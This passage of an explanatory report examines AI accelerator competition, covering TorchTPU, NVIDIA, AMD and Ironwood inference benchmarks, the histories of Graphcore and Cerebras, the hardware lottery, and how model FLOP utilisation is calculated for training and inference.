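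The bridge worked best when every chip ran the same program. PyTorch users often break that rule without thinking, for instance by having only one process write a log, and developers had to find and remove such differences themselves. Google later tried TorchAX, which translates PyTorch operations into JAX as the program runs. Each route let people keep their model code but added a layer where things could go wrong.

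TorchTPU, which Google released as open source in October 2026, lets developers use a TPU as an ordinary PyTorch device by naming "tpu" where the program used to name a GPU. PyTorch captures the model's operations, TorchTPU translates them into StableHLO, and XLA compiles them as it would a JAX program. Developers can also run one operation at a time for debugging. Meta already uses TorchTPU for language models, advertising and recommendations, according to Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026). Google reports an MFU of up to 52% when training a small language model with TorchTPU.

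Anthropic, the largest outside buyer, did not wait for any of this and announced a contract for up to one million TPUs in October 2025. Ibarra and colleagues put the commitment at over one million, with about 400,000 bought outright and 600,000 rented through Google's cloud, and say Anthropic uses them mainly for training. Broadcom later disclosed that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 if its business keeps performing well, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*. Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* reports that by Broadcom's third-quarter results, the amounts under discussion had grown to 5 gigawatts in the following year and another 10 the year after.

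Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in that quarter, about 65% more than in the quarter before. At that pace, it would ship a million chips in less than four months. The increase was partly a recovery, since shipments had been almost as high a year earlier. Even so, an order of Anthropic's size shows that compatibility with PyTorch was not an absolute barrier for a buyer with enough engineers.

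### NVIDIA against AMD on the same software

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, the most detailed public comparison of inference speed. It repeats the tests continuously because, it says, new software versions can appear days apart and make older results obsolete. In February, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared two generations of NVIDIA chips with AMD's. At that stage, each user in the standard test sent one request at a time, for example with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out.

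*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a harder test that SemiAnalysis added in August, based on coding agents, programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps. SemiAnalysis recorded its own staff's sessions with such agents, removed the content, and selected 393 sessions to replay. A typical request contains 142,000 tokens of earlier text and produces only 444 new ones. Most of the earlier text repeats from step to step, so a good system stores the intermediate results for that text (the KV cache) instead of recomputing them. The benchmark replays the sessions for an hour with the original pauses, then repeats the run with more sessions at once. Running more sessions raises a chip's total output but slows the output each user receives, so each chip's result is a curve relating the two.

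The tests ran on more than 1,000 chips. They leave no single figure for NVIDIA's lead over AMD's MI355X, because the answer changes with the model and the serving software:

- On Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model, NVIDIA's chips performed over 20 times better than AMD's at 90 tokens a second per user. Both ran SGLang, an open-source serving program.
- On GLM 5.3, NVIDIA was up to 5 times cheaper per token at 150 tokens a second with SGLang. At that speed NVIDIA would still have been cheaper if AMD had given its chips away.
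- With AMD's own serving program, ATOM, the MI355X beat NVIDIA's GB300 racks on cost over part of the range for the same GLM 5.3.
- On Kimi K3, the MI355X was well ahead of the B200 for a time. The model is too large for one B200 server, and the open-source software could not yet combine two techniques the B200 needed.

Both GLM tests used the MI355X, so much of NVIDIA's lead there must come from software. But the two tests measured speed differently, and ATOM did not eliminate the lead everywhere. ATOM also lacks many features, and Quilici and colleagues know of only one small business unit, at Alibaba, that uses it in production. A customer who insists on the common open-source programs faces something closer to the fivefold gap.

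NVIDIA's Blackwell systems led in a second agent benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at a guaranteed speed. NVIDIA tuned the entries for its newest chips, while Artificial Analysis's staff tuned those for the MI355X and NVIDIA's older H200. Artificial Analysis warns that the latter two may have more room to improve as a result. Some of the measured lead may therefore reflect who did the tuning, although a vendor's tuning is also part of what a customer pays for.

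### NVIDIA against Google

SemiAnalysis published the first independent inference results for Ironwood in September 2026. It ran Qwen3.5 in 8-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's B200 and B300 and on Ironwood, where it used a version of TorchTPU that Google had not yet released.

At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. At 20 tokens a second, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200, nearly all because of its lower price. Its output per chip was only 5% higher at that speed and was lower than the B200's over most of the range. The figures imply that a B200 costs about 43% more per hour than Ironwood, based on SemiAnalysis's own estimates of hourly costs. Ironwood users also waited longer for the first token at 20 tokens a second, an average of 5.4 seconds against 3.75 on the B200.

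NVIDIA stayed ahead where its chips could use features that Ironwood or its public software lacked. Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less accurate. Google's outside customers also did not yet have a fully tuned version of disaggregated serving, in which some chips read prompts and others write answers. With disaggregated serving, NVIDIA's GB300 racks delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood in the middle of the range.

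Qwen3.5 may be a favourable choice for the TPU. Google picked it as the first model for the new software, and Ibarra and colleagues think it sensible to begin with models whose matrices fit the TPU. Models with awkwardly shaped matrices need new kernels just to perform as well. Preparing Qwen3.5 took hundreds of hours of engineering. The result shows that a well-prepared TPU can compete on cost, but it is weak evidence of how the TPU would perform with a model that nobody has prepared.

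A price advantage can also benefit customers who never switch. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole NVIDIA fleet before deploying any TPUs, because the threat of buying elsewhere got it better terms. If so, a count of TPUs misses the effect of competition on NVIDIA's prices.

### Gains on unchanged chips

AMD's MI355X, running SGLang, had matched the B200, running vLLM (another open-source serving program), on cost per token for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 21 August 2026, improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead without any change to either chip.

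Single changes to the software often made a large difference:

| Change | Chips | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop recompiling a kernel for each new text length | NVIDIA or AMD, running SGLang | 27% more output |
| Keep overflow from the KV cache in ordinary memory instead of recomputing it | AMD, running vLLM | 82% more output |
| Split the reading of long prompts into stages | AMD, running ATOM | Output doubled under heavy load |
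| Use smaller blocks for computing than for fetching | Ironwood | 49% more output on a very small model |

Most of these numbers come from the engineers who made the changes, who measured them at settings where the old code did badly, so multiplying the gains together would exaggerate the total. Some changes also made other measures worse. One scheduling fix raised SGLang's output by 141% but lengthened the median wait for a first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Still, several of the gains exceed the 19% difference in cost between Ironwood and the B200, so the ranking of the two chips could reverse within weeks.

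Claims about new hardware can hide the same effect. CoreWeave reported that a rack of Rubin chips produces ten times the output per megawatt of a GB200 rack at about 150 tokens a second per user. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) points out that the GB200 figure dated from 2025. Compared with GB300 racks running July 2026 software, Rubin produced about twice as much per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and its lead peaked at about four times near 200. The GB300 is a better chip than the GB200, so software explains only part of the difference. SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's measurements.

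### Whether compilers and AI-written kernels are eroding the advantage

If a compiler can turn any PyTorch program into good code for any chip, existing CUDA programs lose much of their value. By some estimates, 85% of AI applications use PyTorch, so a chip maker that supports it well reaches most of the market at once. Amazon released TorchNeuron, a similar tool for its Trainium chips, a day before Google released TorchTPU. In a guide to its October 2026 conference, PyTorch (2026) listed sessions on chips from Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel, IBM and Arm.

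AI systems that write code could remove much of the remaining work. With TorchTPU, Google released tools that plug into AI coding assistants and help them move PyTorch models to TPUs, diagnose faults and tune inference. Writing kernels is a promising task for such systems, because a kernel is short and a program can check both its speed and its output. If an AI system could write a kernel in an afternoon that would take a specialist weeks, a chipmaker would need far fewer specialists to support a new chip.

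NVIDIA's own kernels are also less durable than analysts often imply by calling CUDA a "moat". The matrix kernels tuned for Hopper, the H100's generation, do not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to write new ones. Rubin can reuse Blackwell's kernels, but Feynman, the generation after Rubin, will need new ones. At each such change, NVIDIA has to regain part of its lead, and a competitor with good tools has a chance to catch up.

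One reply is that software can run on a chip without running fast. TorchTPU removes the need to translate programs into JAX, but fast inference still depends on hand-written Pallas kernels. Kimi K3 could handle short requests on AMD's chips on the day of its release, but the open-source version was unusable for long agent sessions during the first week. New techniques also usually reach NVIDIA's chips first. In August 2026, vLLM could split a single long text across several NVIDIA chips but not across several AMD chips.

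AI-written kernels are hard to test. Some of the worst faults that the AgentX work exposed did not slow the system down. In one, SGLang stored parts of the KV cache in the wrong place, and a model found only 2 of 128 facts hidden in long prompts. After the fix, it found all 128. The faulty version would have passed a speed test. Other bugs appeared only after long runs with nearly full memory. Automatic checks on a single kernel would miss many of these faults. Google's tuning tools were still in preview in October 2026, and NVIDIA's engineers can also use AI coding assistants, so better tools may not narrow the gap.

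Evidence from 2026 suggests that NVIDIA's advantage has shrunk most among the largest buyers. Anthropic, Meta and Google can afford engineers to adapt a few important models to another chip, and they spread that cost over hundreds of thousands of chips. A small company that wants to run a new open model on the day it is released still has good reason to rent NVIDIA chips. Because the five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing capacity, incompatible software may constrain most customers but affect a much smaller share of the chips.

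## Why Cerebras and Graphcore had to find software for new chip designs

Cerebras, in California, and Graphcore, in Bristol, each started in 2016 with a new kind of chip for neural networks. Neither had Google's guaranteed workloads or NVIDIA's income from video games. Each had to write software to run ordinary models on its chip and find customers whose models suited the design.

Cerebras and Graphcore were trying to cut the time that a GPU's arithmetic circuits spend waiting for data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SRAM, the memory on the chip itself, is much faster but takes up far more silicon per byte, so a GPU has little of it. Both companies left out HBM and put SRAM next to every core.

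### Graphcore's IPU

Graphcore calls its chip an Intelligence Processing Unit, or IPU. Jia, Tillman and colleagues (2019) measured the first version with small test programs in *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking*. Their employer, the trading firm Citadel, paid for the study, but Graphcore lent them the machine and checked the manuscript for mistakes.

The first IPU has 1,216 tiles, each with one core and 256 KiB of memory, for a total of 304 MiB. A core can read only its own tile's memory, and every read takes six clock cycles. Together the tiles can read 45 terabytes a second, about 13 times the HBM bandwidth of the H100, which NVIDIA released three years later.

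The tiles alternate between computing and exchanging data. Each tile works on the data in its own memory, then waits for the slowest tile to finish before they all exchange results over a network on the chip. In the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplication described earlier, the inputs, weights and results take up about 100 MB at 16 bits per number, or 83 KB per tile if the software spreads them evenly. Each tile computes its own part of the result, but it needs numbers stored on other tiles, and these arrive during the exchange phases.

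The IPU's design suits irregular work. GPU threads run in groups that carry out the same instruction at the same time, and a group slows down if its threads take different branches or read scattered addresses. On an IPU, every tile can run a different program without a loss of speed. That could help with sparse networks, in which most of the weights are zero and the program skips the zeros.

The IPU's advantage was smaller on ordinary dense matrices. Jia and colleagues found the IPU clearly faster than NVIDIA's V100, the leading GPU of the time, in 32-bit arithmetic. They found no clear winner in mixed precision, which uses 16-bit inputs and 32-bit sums. AI developers were already moving to mixed precision for training.

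### Cerebras's wafer-scale engine

Chip factories print many copies of a chip on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras keeps almost the whole wafer as a single chip. Its area is 46,225 square millimetres, compared with about 840 for the largest earlier chip, according to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock-market listing. Cerebras had to run wires across the strips where a factory would normally cut. A chip this large will always contain defects, so Cerebras also added spare cores and connections that route data around faulty cores.

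The current version, the WSE-3, has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of SRAM, or about 49 KB per core. Together, its cores can read 21 petabytes a second. Each core exchanges data with its neighbours across the wafer. Cerebras also designed the cores to skip multiplications by zero, so it too expected sparse networks to matter.

Cerebras advertises that its wafer-sized chip has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's B200. The ratio is accurate, but it compares Cerebras's on-chip memory with the B200's off-chip memory (HBM), which runs at 8 terabytes a second, and leaves out the B200's own on-chip SRAM. It also compares a whole wafer with a package that contains about one twenty-ninth as much processor silicon. For the same area of silicon, the advantage is about 90-fold.

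### What each company had to write

Existing CUDA kernels were no use on either chip. They were written for hardware with one large memory in which any thread can read any address. Neither chip has such a memory, so somebody had to decide where on the chip to put every piece of a model and when to move it.

Graphcore built Poplar, a programming system with its own compiler. The programmer describes how data flow between operations, and the compiler places the data on tiles and schedules the exchanges between them. Graphcore also wrote libraries for linear algebra and machine learning that divide data among the tiles, and connected them to frameworks such as PyTorch. Each tile's 256 KiB of memory must hold its program as well as its data, so a careless layout can make a program too big to run on an IPU, whereas on a GPU it usually makes the program slow.

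Cerebras wrote a compiler that maps PyTorch models onto the wafer, a program that serves finished models to users, and another that runs several machines as one. The company says customers don't have to write low-level code or divide a model among machines themselves, as GPU users often do. But customers depend on Cerebras's compiler for every operation their model uses.

Neither company could finish this job, because researchers kept changing their models. The largest change was in size. Inception V4, an image classifier from 2016, has 41.1 million parameters and takes up 82 MB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits easily on one IPU. In December 2019, Jia and colleagues judged that one IPU had enough memory for many models of the time. Five months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and needs 350 GB at the same precision, or the memory of about 1,100 of those IPUs.

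### Reading a model from SRAM and from HBM

A language model writes one token at a time, and an ordinary dense model uses all its weights for each token. The time needed to read the weights therefore limits how fast one user can receive an answer. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of weights at 16 bits, or two bytes each:

| | First Graphcore IPU | Cerebras WSE-3 | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
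| Memory for the weights | 304 MiB of SRAM | 44 GB of SRAM | 80 GB of HBM |
| Bandwidth | 45 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Chips needed to hold 140 GB | 440 | 4 | 2 |
| Time to read 140 GB at one chip's bandwidth | 3.1 milliseconds | 6.7 microseconds | 42 milliseconds |
| Most tokens a second at that rate | 320 | 150,000 | 24 |

One wafer has about 6,300 times the bandwidth of one H100, but the speeds users see differ far less. When Cerebras opened its inference service in August 2024, it advertised about 450 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model of this size. That is 0.3% of the limit in the table. Gwern's *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* cites a Cerebras benchmark in which the same model ran 20 times as fast on Cerebras hardware as on H100s. In its 2026 prospectus, Cerebras claims to deliver answers up to 15 times as fast as leading GPU systems.

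Part of the difference comes from splitting a model across GPUs. Eight H100s that each read an eighth of every matrix could in principle produce about 190 tokens a second for one user, instead of 24.

The other part comes from the wafer. The 21 petabytes a second is the total for all 900,000 cores, but a token passes through a model's layers in order. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so each of four wafers would hold 20. If every layer has its own region of the wafer, a token uses about a twentieth of a wafer's bandwidth at any moment, and the limit drops from 150,000 tokens a second to about 7,500. Doing the arithmetic and passing results between cores and between wafers take more time. The other regions can work on tokens for other users, which raises the total output but doesn't give anyone a faster answer.

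Serving many users at once takes memory, which is scarce on the wafer. Four wafers hold 176 GB, which leaves 36 GB after loading the weights of Llama 3.1 70B. The KV cache has to fit in that space, and it takes about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits. The system needs about 80 tokens in progress at once to keep all 80 layers busy. If those tokens come from 80 users, the spare memory holds only about 1,400 tokens of text for each user. A single session of 100,000 tokens, shorter than the typical request in SemiAnalysis's test with coding agents, would fill nearly all of the 36 GB. Cerebras can use more wafers, or store the numbers in fewer bits at some risk to accuracy, but larger models also run short of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs 46 wafers at 16 bits for its weights alone.

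The four wafers contain about 116 times as much processor silicon as one B200 package, which can hold the same 140 GB in its 186 GB of HBM. That ratio leaves out the silicon in the HBM. GPUs also close much of the gap in total output by reading each weight once and using it for many users. The wafer therefore appeals most to customers who will pay more for a fast answer, such as programmers waiting for a coding agent.

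Cerebras has started to pass part of the work to GPUs. When a model processes a prompt, it can handle many tokens together and use each weight many times after reading it once, so very fast memory helps less. Chief executive Andrew Feldman said in November 2026 that Cerebras's cloud now used AMD's GPUs to process prompts, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters*. The wafers then generate the answers. Cerebras expects the combination to produce up to five times as many tokens per megawatt, Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* reports. If it does, GPUs could have done much of the wafers' earlier work with less power.

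### Graphcore's sale to SoftBank

Graphcore raised about $700 million, and Microsoft began offering its IPUs to some Azure cloud customers in November 2019. Investors valued Graphcore at $2.8 billion in 2020. But a deal with Microsoft fell through, according to Tweakers' *Britse AI-chipfabrikant Graphcore wordt overgenomen door SoftBank*, and Graphcore never gained a large cloud customer to replace Microsoft.

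Graphcore's revenue fell 46% to $2.7 million in 2022, and its loss before tax grew to $204.6 million, Data Center Dynamics reported from the company's accounts. Graphcore cut its staff by a fifth and closed its offices in Norway, Japan and South Korea. It had $157 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK’s Nvidia Rival, Graphcore, Needs Funds After Loss Widens* (2023), enough to last about nine months at that year's rate of loss. The company warned that it might not survive unless it raised new money by May 2024.

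Graphcore's 2023 accounts were its last before the sale. They showed revenue of $4 million, although Nigel Toon, the chief executive, had said in 2019 that revenue would reach $1 billion by 2024, according to Sifted's *Graphcore — bought by SoftBank for $600m+ — made $4m in revenue in 2023* (2024). That $4 million would have bought about 120 H100s at their release price. Graphcore's loss shrank by about a third, but it had only $69 million in cash left. It had also closed its Chinese business because of export controls, according to a longer copy of the article on BeBeez.

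SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought Graphcore in July 2024. Neither company published the price, but insideHPC's *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (2024) cites press reports of roughly $600 million. That is about a fifth of Graphcore's 2020 valuation and less than investors had put in. Toon confirmed to Sifted that employees with ordinary shares received nothing.

Graphcore now develops chips for SoftBank, which also controls the chip designer Arm. Ekonomim's *SoftBank'tan dev hamle* reports that SoftBank later invested another $457 million in Graphcore, and that Graphcore plans to open engineering sites in India and double its specialist staff in Britain. Some of the money is for tools to help outside programmers adapt to the IPU. Graphcore was still trying to complete these tools years after its first chip. Its financial results since the sale are harder to follow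 because it extended its next accounting period to March 2025, according to Companies House, the British company register. Those accounts therefore cover six months under its old owners and nine under SoftBank.

### How Cerebras turned to inference

Cerebras had a slow start too. It delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, mostly to supercomputing centres and life sciences companies. In a section of their prospectus letter called "The Wrong Time", the founders write that GPUs "were not yet the bottleneck" in these years and that they had struggled to find buyers for their own machines. Cerebras's revenue in 2022 was $24.6 million, nine times Graphcore's but tiny for a chip company.

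Cerebras's revenue then grew to $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025. Nearly all of this growth came from Abu Dhabi. The technology group G42 accounted for 85% of revenue in 2024 and 24% in 2025, when the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence accounted for another 62%. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* called this kind of growth fragile because so much of it came from a few large projects. Accounting rules also class the two customers as related to each other, so they are less independent than they look.

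Before Cerebras launched its inference service in August 2024, customers bought a machine and had to get their models running on it with unfamiliar software. Customers of the service send text to a model that Cerebras has already installed and pay for the tokens it returns. They don't have to compile anything for the wafer, and may not know which chip runs the model. Cerebras still has to adapt each model, but only once for all users, and most popular models are variants of the Transformer.

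OpenAI became Cerebras's largest customer. In December 2025, it agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity over several years in a contract worth more than $20 billion, about 40 times Cerebras's revenue for that year. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion. If Cerebras misses delivery dates or provides poor service, OpenAI can end part or all of the contract and may then be able to demand immediate repayment of the loan. The contract also stops Cerebras from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors, which makes it harder to find other customers as large.

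Cerebras went public on the Nasdaq in May 2026, with a final prospectus dated 13 May and delivery of the shares expected two days later (Cerebras, 2026). The shares closed at $97.75 on 12 November, according to *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*, an article on a German investor site. That was 47% below the initial offering price, which implies an offering price of about $185. The shares rose by well over 10% that evening, after the company announced its third-quarter results and a contract with Microsoft.

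Cerebras's revenue for the quarter was $210.8 million under standard accounting rules, up 55% from a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours*. Adjusted revenue, the measure the company prefers, was $230.9 million, up 70%. Cloud and other services brought in $144.9 million of the adjusted figure, nearly four times as much as a year before, while hardware sales fell by 11%. Cerebras made 12 cents a share after adjustments but lost 67 cents under standard rules. Two customers still accounted for about 72% of revenue, according to onvista's *Cerebras* (2026).

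A shortage of data-centre space now limits Cerebras and has put it behind schedule on its OpenAI contract. Feldman said the company also lacked the capacity for a broad release of Ultrafast, a faster version of OpenAI's service. Cerebras has arranged for 700 megawatts of data-centre power by the end of 2027, less than the OpenAI contract alone will eventually require. It expects cloud revenue to stay flat in the fourth quarter but total revenue to reach about $320 million, so hardware sales would have to double to roughly $175 million. For 2027 it expects revenue of about $2.85 billion, according to UA.News' *Cerebras shares rise 13% after quarterly report and Microsoft deal*.

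Even so, Cerebras remains small. In May 2026 it said it had installed more than 100 exaflops of computing power, or 100 quintillion operations a second. If these are 16-bit operations, they amount to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so leaving out Cerebras lowered that estimate by only about 0.5%.

### The hardware lottery

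*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced its title as a term for when a research idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices, and the field neglected neural networks for decades. Then researchers found that graphics chips (GPUs) could do this multiplication well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

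Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but the chips shared no software and had no mass market to pay for new versions. The AI languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, were made for logical rules and were awkward for writing neural networks.

Hooker thought that specialised AI chips would make the problem worse. A new chip cost $30–80 million to develop and took two to three years, and it paid off only if people still wanted the same calculations several years later. Chip makers therefore optimised for established methods, above all matrix multiplication. Capsule networks, a proposed type of image classifier, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker argued that this made it hard for researchers to find out whether capsule networks were better, though she did not claim that they were.

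Hooker's argument about ideas that lacked the right chip can also explain why Graphcore struggled to find ideas that suited its chip. Researchers worked on GPUs, so they developed models that ran well on GPUs, and few tried the irregular and sparse methods that might have shown what an IPU could do. The later history of sparse models fits this account. Many large language models are now sparse in that they use only a few of their blocks for each token, but each block is a dense matrix, which GPUs handle well. Sparsity with scattered zeros, which the IPU and the wafer could exploit better than GPUs, remained a minor technique.

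This does not prove that GPUs decided the outcome. Dense Transformers may be better than the alternatives, in which case Graphcore bet on the wrong method and would have lost even if every researcher had owned an IPU. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to train irregular models at large scale on suitable hardware, and nobody has done so. Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

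Memory explains Graphcore's failure more directly. Its second chip, released in 2020, had about 900 MB, so GPT-3 would still have needed nearly 400 such chips, however good the software. But a piece of Cerebras's WSE-3 the size of a B200 chip holds only about 760 MB, so the amount of SRAM per chip cannot explain the difference between the two companies. The connections matter more. Jia and colleagues measured 7.7 terabytes a second between tiles on one IPU but only 0.108 between two IPUs on the same board, about 70 times less. A model spread over hundreds of IPUs has to send data over such links constantly, whereas on a wafer most of the traffic stays on the silicon.

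Graphcore blamed the economy and weak demand for hardware, according to Alliance News. That may have been part of the problem in 2022, when AI chip sales were nearly flat and Cerebras was also struggling. But it cannot explain Graphcore's results in 2023, when the amount of AI computing power sold each quarter grew sixfold and Cerebras's revenue tripled, while Graphcore's rose by $1.3 million.

Timing still mattered, because Cerebras had enough money to wait for a market. The customers who now pay for its speed hardly existed before 2024, because few people then used models that write thousands of tokens before answering. Graphcore nearly ran out of cash just as that market was forming, though its IPU probably would not have done well there. On bandwidth alone, an IPU would read a 70-billion-parameter model 13 times as fast as an H100, but holding the model would take 440 IPUs with slow links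 between them.

The evidence on price is weaker because neither company published prices that allow a comparison for the same work. Discounts probably could not have saved Graphcore, whose 2022 loss was 76 times its revenue. Cerebras shows that a costly design can sell if it does something GPUs can't. Its adjusted gross margin on cloud services rose to 46.9% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because new customers paid higher prices. The adjusted margin for the whole company was 41%, but onvista reports 20%, half the figure of a year earlier. It is therefore not yet clear that customers pay enough to cover the cost of the chips and the buildings.

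Both companies struggled at first to find software for their chips, but by 2024 this was a much smaller problem for Cerebras. Developers had settled on Transformers, and customers had become used to buying tokens instead of machines, so a chip maker could reach a large market by adapting a handful of models. The narrower focus of research hurt Graphcore's irregular design but helped Cerebras, even though Cerebras had not designed its wafer for language models either.

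Cerebras may now influence which ideas succeed. OpenAI and Cerebras have agreed to design future models and hardware together, so some models may come to depend on very fast on-chip memory. Gwern describes a larger shift, in which the best way to train a model becomes a long chain of small steps that each need the result of the last. A million GPUs could not speed this up much, because extra chips would only add delays. If a wafer did each step 50 times as fast as a GPU, a six-month training run on wafers would take 25 years on GPUs. Gwern gave this shift less than a 25% chance, but thought it likely enough that a company spending $100 billion on GPUs should set aside $100 million for hardware like Cerebras's.

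## How much of a chip's capacity software actually uses

A busy GPU or TPU does far less arithmetic than its rated peak, partly because its arithmetic circuits have to wait for data. Cerebras and Graphcore designed their chips to shorten this wait, but most AI programs still run on GPUs and TPUs. Developers measure the share of the peak that a model uses as model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Chips can be busy and still have a low MFU, but a low MFU at Elon Musk's company xAI led to several press reports in 2026 that most of its chips were idle.

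### Calculating MFU

In a dense model, processing one token takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip)

Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training uses 40% of that peak (an MFU of 40%), the cluster processes about 965,000 tokens a second. At 11%, it processes about 265,000. Training on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for its Llama 3 models, would take the cluster about 180 days at 40% and 655 days at 11%.

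Calculating MFU requires measuring only the elapsed time and the number of tokens processed, and extra work by the chips does not raise it. Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which can increase the arithmetic from six operations per parameter to eight. Chips that do this at 40% MFU are running at up to 53% of their peak speed.

MFU figures from different companies may not be comparable, because a chip has a different peak speed for each number format. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 largely in 8-bit arithmetic. The training run used 14.8 trillion tokens and about 2.66 million hours of GPU time, on a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips. The formula counts only the 37 billion parameters that V3 uses for each token. The formula gives about 343 trillion operations a second per chip,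 which is 35% of the 16-bit peak but 17% of the 8-bit peak. It leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which grows with the length of the text, so it understates the work of training on long documents.

### Where the rest of the speed goes

Some of the loss occurs inside each chip. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplication described earlier, an H100 needs at least 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic but only 0.03 to move the matrices to and from HBM, so memory need not slow this step down. But if a separate kernel then sets the negative numbers in the result to zero, it moves 67 MB, which takes 0.02 milliseconds and adds 14% to the time. A Transformer has many small steps like this between its large multiplications, and a compiler can merge only some of them.

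Chips that split the work have to exchange data. Suppose each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model occupies 16 of the 1,024 chips, so there are 64 copies, each processing different text. After every step, the copies must average their proposed changes to the parameters. At 16 bits per number, each copy's changes take up 140 GB, or 8.75 GB per chip. With a common averaging method, each chip sends about twice its share, or 17.5 GB, which takes 0.35 seconds over a link of 50 GB a second, typical for an H100 cluster. A step on 4 million tokens takes about four seconds at 40% MFU, so a good program can do most of the exchange while the chips are still computing.

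Keeping the chips busy is harder on a larger cluster. With 16 times as many chips and the same 4 million tokens per step, the arithmetic takes only about a quarter of a second, and the chips take longer to exchange their results than to calculate them. The company can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain step size, the model learns less from each token.

Developers also divide a model's layers into stages, each on its own group of chips. At the start of a step, the later stages are idle until data reach them. The program then calculates the changes to the parameters from the last stage to the first, so the later stages finish early and wait for the first. With *p* stages and *m* batches of data, the idle share of the time is (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1), or 18% for eight stages and 32 batches. More elaborate schedules reduce this loss but usually increase the traffic between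 chips.

In ordinary training, every chip has to finish a step before any of them can start the next, so one slow chip delays all the others. If each chip has a one-in-1,000 chance of running slowly during a step, perhaps because it is too hot, 64% of steps on 1,024 chips will include a slow one, as will practically every step on 16,000 chips.

Chips and cables also fail. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Each interruption wastes the time needed to restart and any work done since the program last saved its state. Meta still spent more than 90% of the period on useful training. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and if each stop wasted 15 minutes, the chips would lose half their time. Runs of that size need faster ways to save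 and restart, or programs that can continue without the broken machine. Developers often measure MFU only while a program is running, so those figures leave out the time lost to failures.

Reinforcement learning, which AI companies use to improve a model's reasoning, is usually even less efficient. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training program makes the better attempts more likely. Much of the time goes into writing the attempts, which is inference. The attempts also vary widely in length. If most take 5,000 tokens and a few take 50,000, the chips spend about nine tenths of the round finishing those few. Developers can start the next round early, but its first attempts then come from a slightly outdated model, which can make training less stable. Writing a token takes only two operations per parameter, so the factor of six does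 not apply to this part of the work, and an MFU that includes a lot of reinforcement learning is hard to compare with one for ordinary training.

### Why inference leaves arithmetic circuits idle

A chip generating text has to read the model's weights for every new token, but it can use each read for many users. The batch size is the number of texts it is generating together.

With 8-bit weights, each parameter is one byte. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it reads *N* parameters in *N* ÷ 3.35 trillion seconds. At its 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second, it does the arithmetic for a batch of *B* texts in 2 × *N* × *B* ÷ 1,979 trillion seconds. The two times are equal when *B* is 1,979 ÷ (2 × 3.35), or about 295. With smaller batches, the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time while the chip reads parameters from memory. *N* cancels out, so the threshold is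 the same for a dense model of any size.

For a model with 70 billion parameters on one H100, the limits are:

| Batch size | Time per token | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 milliseconds | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 21 milliseconds | 48 | 1,530 | 11% |
| 295 | 21 milliseconds | 48 | 14,100 | 100% |
| 590 | 42 milliseconds | 24 | 14,100 | 100% |

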